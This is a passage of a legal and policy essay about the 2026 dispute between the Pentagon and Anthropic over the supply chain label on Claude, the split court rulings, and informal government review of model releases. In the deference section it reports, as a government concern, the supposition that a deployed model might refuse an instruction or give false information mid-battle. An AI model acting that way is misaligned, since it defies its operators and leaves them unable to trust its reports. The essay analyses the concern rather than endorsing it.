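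OpenAI's history supports only part of this thought experiment. Several senior employees left in 2020 and 2021 and founded Anthropic, which shows how much talent a company can lose. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and remained a leading developer, even after more of its best-known researchers left in 2024. A developer can evidently survive the loss of famous people if most of the others stay and it can hire replacements. A seized company might find it much harder to keep employees and hire new ones, particularly if its staff thought the seizure was wrong.

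A finished model would also remain usable if the staff who built it resigned. Given the chips and software, engineers from a cloud company or a defense contractor could run it without knowing how to train the next one. jhallard accepts that military users often value reliability more than having the newest system, though in cyberwarfare a small lead may matter a great deal. Resignations would do little to hinder a government that only wanted to stop a model.

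AI has also weakened the staff's position because it now writes most of the code at the leading developers. Officials who seized a model's weights would also get a system that does much of the engineers' work. jhallard calls the employees' bargaining power a "depreciating asset" for this reason. A developer that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers may collapse under pressure, whereas one with 15 executives overseeing automated research would resemble an ordinary defense contractor. On this view, a government could wait until it needed far fewer people's cooperation.

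But besides writing code, research requires deciding which experiments deserve scarce computing power and whether surprising results are real, and jhallard thinks nobody knows how much of that work AI can take over. Automation also speeds up the captured company's rivals, so a model whose development has stalled may fall behind faster than it would have a few years ago.

If the government seized one developer, its researchers could join an American competitor and continue much the same work. If it seized all the leading developers at once, researchers would have fewer choices, and some might go abroad. The government could partly restrict such moves. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred Americans without a license from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, and the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. A similar rule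 could keep American researchers out of some foreign laboratories, but they could still stay in the United States and do other work.

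## Court review and compliance without a court ruling

No court has ruled on an attempt to seize a frontier AI developer. The closest test so far is the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over military uses of the company's AI model, Claude. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of defense work, but did not take any property. Two federal courts reached opposite conclusions about whether it could apply that label.

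### The two uses Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 they signed a two-year agreement. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

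In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon held that the law should set the limits on military operations, and that no company should have a veto over them.

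Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might instead use the DPA to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because they treat the company as both dangerous and indispensable. A government lawyer could respond that a supplier poses the greatest risk when the military depends on it.

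Amodei wrote publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump posted on social media, ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label in his own post. He also forbade any company that does business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Several agencies cut off Claude within hours. The formal decision on the label is dated March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day.

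### Two supply chain laws

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Congress wrote the older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared attacks on military computer systems through their suppliers. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence and weapons, but only to reduce the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. The secretary must also find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and explain the decision to Congress.

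The other statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition of risk is similar but refers to "any person" instead of an adversary. It also covers someone who might extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product. A supplier challenging an exclusion under the 2018 law must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

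Neither law lets officials take a developer's weights, give orders to its engineers or switch off its service to private customers, and neither provides for compensation. A label can still do serious damage. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, and the company estimated that the full set of restrictions would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. An official could therefore threaten a label to get a developer to change its terms, even with no power to write them. As of September 2026, Anthropic was the only American company to have received a label, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

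Anthropic challenged both designations on March 9, in separate courts.

| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute behind the label | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's post, Hegseth's post and the label | The label |
| First ruling | March 26: judge blocks all three | April 8: court leaves the label in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: Anthropic wins nearly everything | September 25: government wins, 2 to 1 |
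| Bad motive needed for a "risk" | Yes | No |
| Free speech and due process claims | Succeeded | Failed |

### Retaliation for speech

Judge Rita Lin decided the California case by summary judgment, which a judge can grant without a trial when the important facts are undisputed. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, but the case was about whether it could punish one in this way.

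A company that claims retaliation under the First Amendment must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government must then prove that it would have done the same thing anyway.

The government argued that the dispute was about a contract, so no speech was involved. It said the Pentagon would have seen the same risk even if Anthropic had refused the clause without any public statement. It also pointed out that Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years without punishment, and that officials acted only after the company refused the clause.

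Lin rejected the argument largely because of what officials had written. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In the memorandum justifying the label, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had risen. The two restrictions had been in place for two years while the government praised Anthropic's work, and nobody had raised a supply chain concern until the dispute became public. The government also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the clause would not have saved the company.

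Courts apply a more lenient test to the government when it manages its own employees and contractors than when it regulates the public. Lin held that this test did not apply, because a ban on private companies' unrelated dealings with Anthropic went far beyond managing a contract. She added that Anthropic would win even under the lenient test, since the government had no evidence that such broad measures were necessary.

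Her reasoning would help a developer much less against an administration that chose its words carefully. If Hegseth had said nothing in public, declined to renew the contract and recorded only technical concerns, Anthropic would have had little direct evidence of retaliation.

### Notice before punishment

Lin also ruled that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. The government must normally offer a company a hearing if it damages the company's reputation and also takes away a legal right, but reputational damage alone does not require one. Anthropic had lost its right to compete for federal work on the same terms as other companies.

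Anthropic learned the factual basis for the label only after it sued. Lin thought earlier notice would have mattered because Michael's main fear was based on a technical mistake. He had written that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change its behavior, in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each version before approving it.

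Lin accepted that in an emergency the government can act before giving notice, as it does when it freezes a suspected terrorist group's money, but she found no such urgency here. She relied partly on an August 2026 D.C. Circuit decision that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, notice and a chance to reply before labeling it a Chinese military company.

A developer could cite this part of the ruling against a sudden order under another statute, but the government would often have a stronger claim of emergency. For example, officials who believed that a foreign spy service was using a model could argue that a week's notice would let the spies keep using it for another week.

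### The statute and the missing paperwork

The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all commerce with Anthropic and asked Lin to treat that part of his post as having no legal effect. She refused because a cabinet secretary had announced a final decision, effective immediately, and the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly declining to hire companies that ignored it. On her reasoning, an official cannot avoid review by issuing an order on social media.

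On the label, Lin held that section 3252 is about "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". By summer the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model. It argued instead that the company might poison a future version, but conceded that Claude posed no greater technical risk than other companies' models, which left distrust of Anthropic as its only basis for the label. Lin wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or being stubborn about a contract.

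The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but the government's files and his letters to Congress contained no discussion of any. Under the Pentagon's rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have provided the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract.

Lin concluded that the official reasons appeared to be a pretext. Michael finished his four-page memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On March 4, a day after the formal decision, Michael wrote to Amodei about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here". The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws. A government lawyer could plausibly argue that the contract talks were meant to reduce the risk from Anthropic, but it is harder to explain why officials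 would seek more sensitive work from a suspected saboteur.

### The claim against the president's power

Anthropic lost one of its claims, which was that Trump had no power under any statute or the Constitution to order every agency to stop using its products. The steel companies had made a similar argument in *Youngstown*. Lin rejected the claim because Anthropic had cited four procurement laws only in passing. She relied on *Dalton v. Specter*, a 1994 Supreme Court decision which held that a claim that the president exceeded a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim. Anthropic therefore had to show that Trump had clearly exceeded any constitutional authority of his own, and it had not.

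This does not weaken *Youngstown* much in a case of seizure. Truman took over private steel mills, while Trump told federal agencies which software to stop using, and a president has a much stronger claim to direct federal agencies than to run private businesses. But a developer cannot count on judges to identify the laws a president has ignored, so its lawyers would have to take the court through the seizure and requisition statutes one by one.

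### What Lin ordered

Lin declared the government's actions unlawful, set aside the label and Hegseth's ban on commerce, and permanently barred agencies from carrying out Trump's order. The president was not a defendant, so her ruling applied to the officials who would have to obey him. The Pentagon could still use ordinary procurement rules to stop buying Claude.

The judge refused to delay the injunction for even seven days, because the government had complied with her preliminary order for five months without identifying any harm. The government had appealed the preliminary order on April 2. The appeals court for the western states put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and the appeal was still open in October. The Clearinghouse's summary from that month does not mention a separate appeal from the August judgment, although Huamani (2026), in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic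 for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal*, expected the government to fight the judgment.

### The argument for deference

The government has a serious reply to Lin, which first argues that a judge's mistake could do more harm than the Pentagon's. If the Pentagon wrongly excludes Claude, Anthropic loses sales and the military uses another model. But a model that a judge wrongly kept in place might refuse an instruction or give false information in the middle of a battle, and officials, not the judge, would have to answer for any deaths.

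Justice Department lawyers also told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like physical hardware. Testers can try thousands of prompts and still miss a behavior that appears only in rare conditions. Good test results for one version prove little about the next, so the military has to rely partly on the good faith of the people who train the model. The officials who negotiated with those people for months are better placed than a judge to assess that good faith.

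The Pentagon had some grounds for concern. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use, but a commander might not want to depend on a supplier's reassurance. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer in the D.C. Circuit, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

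Congress wrote both laws to deal with risk. A secretary who had to wait for proof of sabotage could use them only after the damage was done. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

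These are good reasons to let the Pentagon stop using Claude, but much weaker reasons to forbid a defense contractor from using Claude for payroll. The opacity argument also applies to every frontier developer's models, so although it can explain why trust matters, a judge still has to ask why officials stopped trusting this company.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the government from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the label under the 2018 law while the case continued. The judges weighed the financial harm to Anthropic against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology during an active military conflict. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes their description of that harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Anthropic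 still had a supply chain label in April, even though it had won an injunction in California in March.

At the argument on May 19, Judge Gregory Katsas set aside the fear that Anthropic could shut Claude off remotely but remained concerned that the model is unpredictable. Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that if the government doesn't trust the model, it can stop doing business with the company.

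Katsas and Rao ruled for the government on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that they found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude posed a risk in the Pentagon's information systems, whether the Pentagon or its contractors installed it. They also said the Pentagon is owed "more deference" when it assesses national security.

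The majority read the 2018 law broadly. It took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean declining to allow something, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Neither definition requires a bad motive, so the risk depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". A supplier can therefore be a risk because it openly enforces limits in its contract.

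Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes any contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, says the decision could turn a defense against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threat in its own words.

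Henderson's reading fits ordinary language better, because readers wouldn't expect a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions to cover license terms. The majority's reading is still reasonable, because Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs and wrote "any person" where the older law uses "adversary". The different wording also means that both courts could be right about their own statutes, but not about the Constitution, because the D.C. Circuit rejected free speech and due process claims much like the ones Lin accepted.

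For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems under the 2018 law. Lin's ruling stops it from enforcing Hegseth's wider ban on commerce with Anthropic, and civilian agencies from carrying out Trump's order. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

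### Months in court, hours offline

Lin issued her first injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, but delayed it for a week so the government could appeal. Her final ruling came exactly six months after Trump's post. The D.C. Circuit took 30 days to refuse a stay and 200 days to decide the case, partly because the judges twice called for more briefs. By comparison, the Commerce Department's export control letter of June 12 took two Anthropic models offline in an evening, and Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later. If Anthropic had sued that night and a judge had worked at Lin's pace, the first injunction would have come on June 29, one day before the withdrawal.

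A judge can issue a temporary restraining order quickly, sometimes on the same day, but the company has to show a strong case before the government has had time to answer. The steel companies failed to get one in April 1952, but the Supreme Court decided their case 55 days after Truman's order to seize their mills. That case was mainly about whether the president had the power at all. A case about a model's dangerous abilities could require classified evidence and technical experts, and judges would probably be slower to overrule the government.

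A court can lift an order, return a data center or make officials delete a copy of the weights, but it can't make them forget what they learned from studying the model or bring back customers who have signed with a competitor. Lin could not compensate Anthropic for lost sales, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not provide for damages. A company seeking money would need a separate claim, such as one for a taking.

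A developer fighting an export control order would also have fewer arguments than Anthropic had in California. Lin relied on the Administrative Procedure Act when she ruled on the meaning of section 3252, the missing paperwork and the pretext. Most export control decisions are exempt from review under that Act. The developer would still have its constitutional claims and could argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers, but courts normally require a very clear violation when a company cannot sue under the Act.

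### Voluntary review

A developer may therefore decide to do what officials ask before they issue any order. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in early June 2026, gives it a formal way to do so through voluntary testing, and a developer that declines the testing breaks no law.

The June letter came less than two weeks later and gave other developers a good reason to cooperate. Limits on who received new models continued in July, after the approved list for Mythos 5. Conner noted that the administration had still not published the framework behind this practice by mid-October.

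The White House denies that it approves releases. This is formally correct, because no statute requires its approval and the executive order disclaims any such power. But Michael, the official who wrote the memorandum on Anthropic, has said that the government can use export controls on laboratories that do not cooperate. Developers who hear this will find it hard to treat the review as optional. Whether this amounts to licensing depends on what would happen to a company that released a model over officials' objections.

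### When a request becomes an order

Courts can review informal pressure. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable. It had no power to ban a book, but its notices mentioned possible prosecution, and the police followed up with visits. The Supreme Court held that this was an unconstitutional system of informal censorship. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), which Lin also cited, the Court held that officials may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it into suppressing someone's speech.

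Michael's statement would be useful evidence of coercion, because it connects cooperation with a specific penalty. The government would reply that an official may tell companies about his legal powers. It could add that these cases protect speech, while delaying the release of a model that can break into computers is a safety measure. That reply would be strong if officials were worried about hacking, but weak if they objected to the model's political answers.

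The more practical problem is finding a plaintiff. A developer that has agreed to a delay wants to stay on good terms with the officials who will review its next model. A customer who loses access has less to fear from those officials, but would have to prove that the government caused the loss. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to federal pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs could not show that the pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, had led to the removal of their posts. A developer's customers would have the same difficulty if the company said it had delayed a model for its own safety reasons. Lin had Hegseth's written post to review, but pressure applied by phone might leave no record.

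### The case for and against informal review

Supporters of informal review can point out that Congress has not passed a licensing law, and that models change faster than formal rules. Officials may know about an attack they cannot describe in public. A private warning lets a developer fix a flaw before release, which is far less disruptive than withdrawing a model from millions of users. If organizations that repair software get a model first, they also have time to fix the vulnerabilities it can find. If officials and developers had agreed on such a procedure before June, Commerce might not have used an order that cut off Americans along with everyone else.

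On the other hand, a developer cannot tell whether it has met an unpublished standard. Nor does the public know whether officials are worried about safety, favoring a competitor or punishing a critic. Lin's findings about the Anthropic label make punishment hard to dismiss as a motive. An approved list helps large institutions that officials already know, while a small company or a foreign hospital may have no way to apply. Congress also loses the chance to decide how much delay to accept in exchange for more safety.

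The need for speed and secrecy justifies only part of the current arrangement. Officials have good reason to keep the details of a software flaw confidential, but they could publish the abilities they test for, a deadline for their answer and the name of the person who decides. A developer that disagreed would then have something specific to challenge in court. A licensing law could require all of this, but it would also give officials a formal power to refuse a release. They now have to find that power in statutes such as the export control law.
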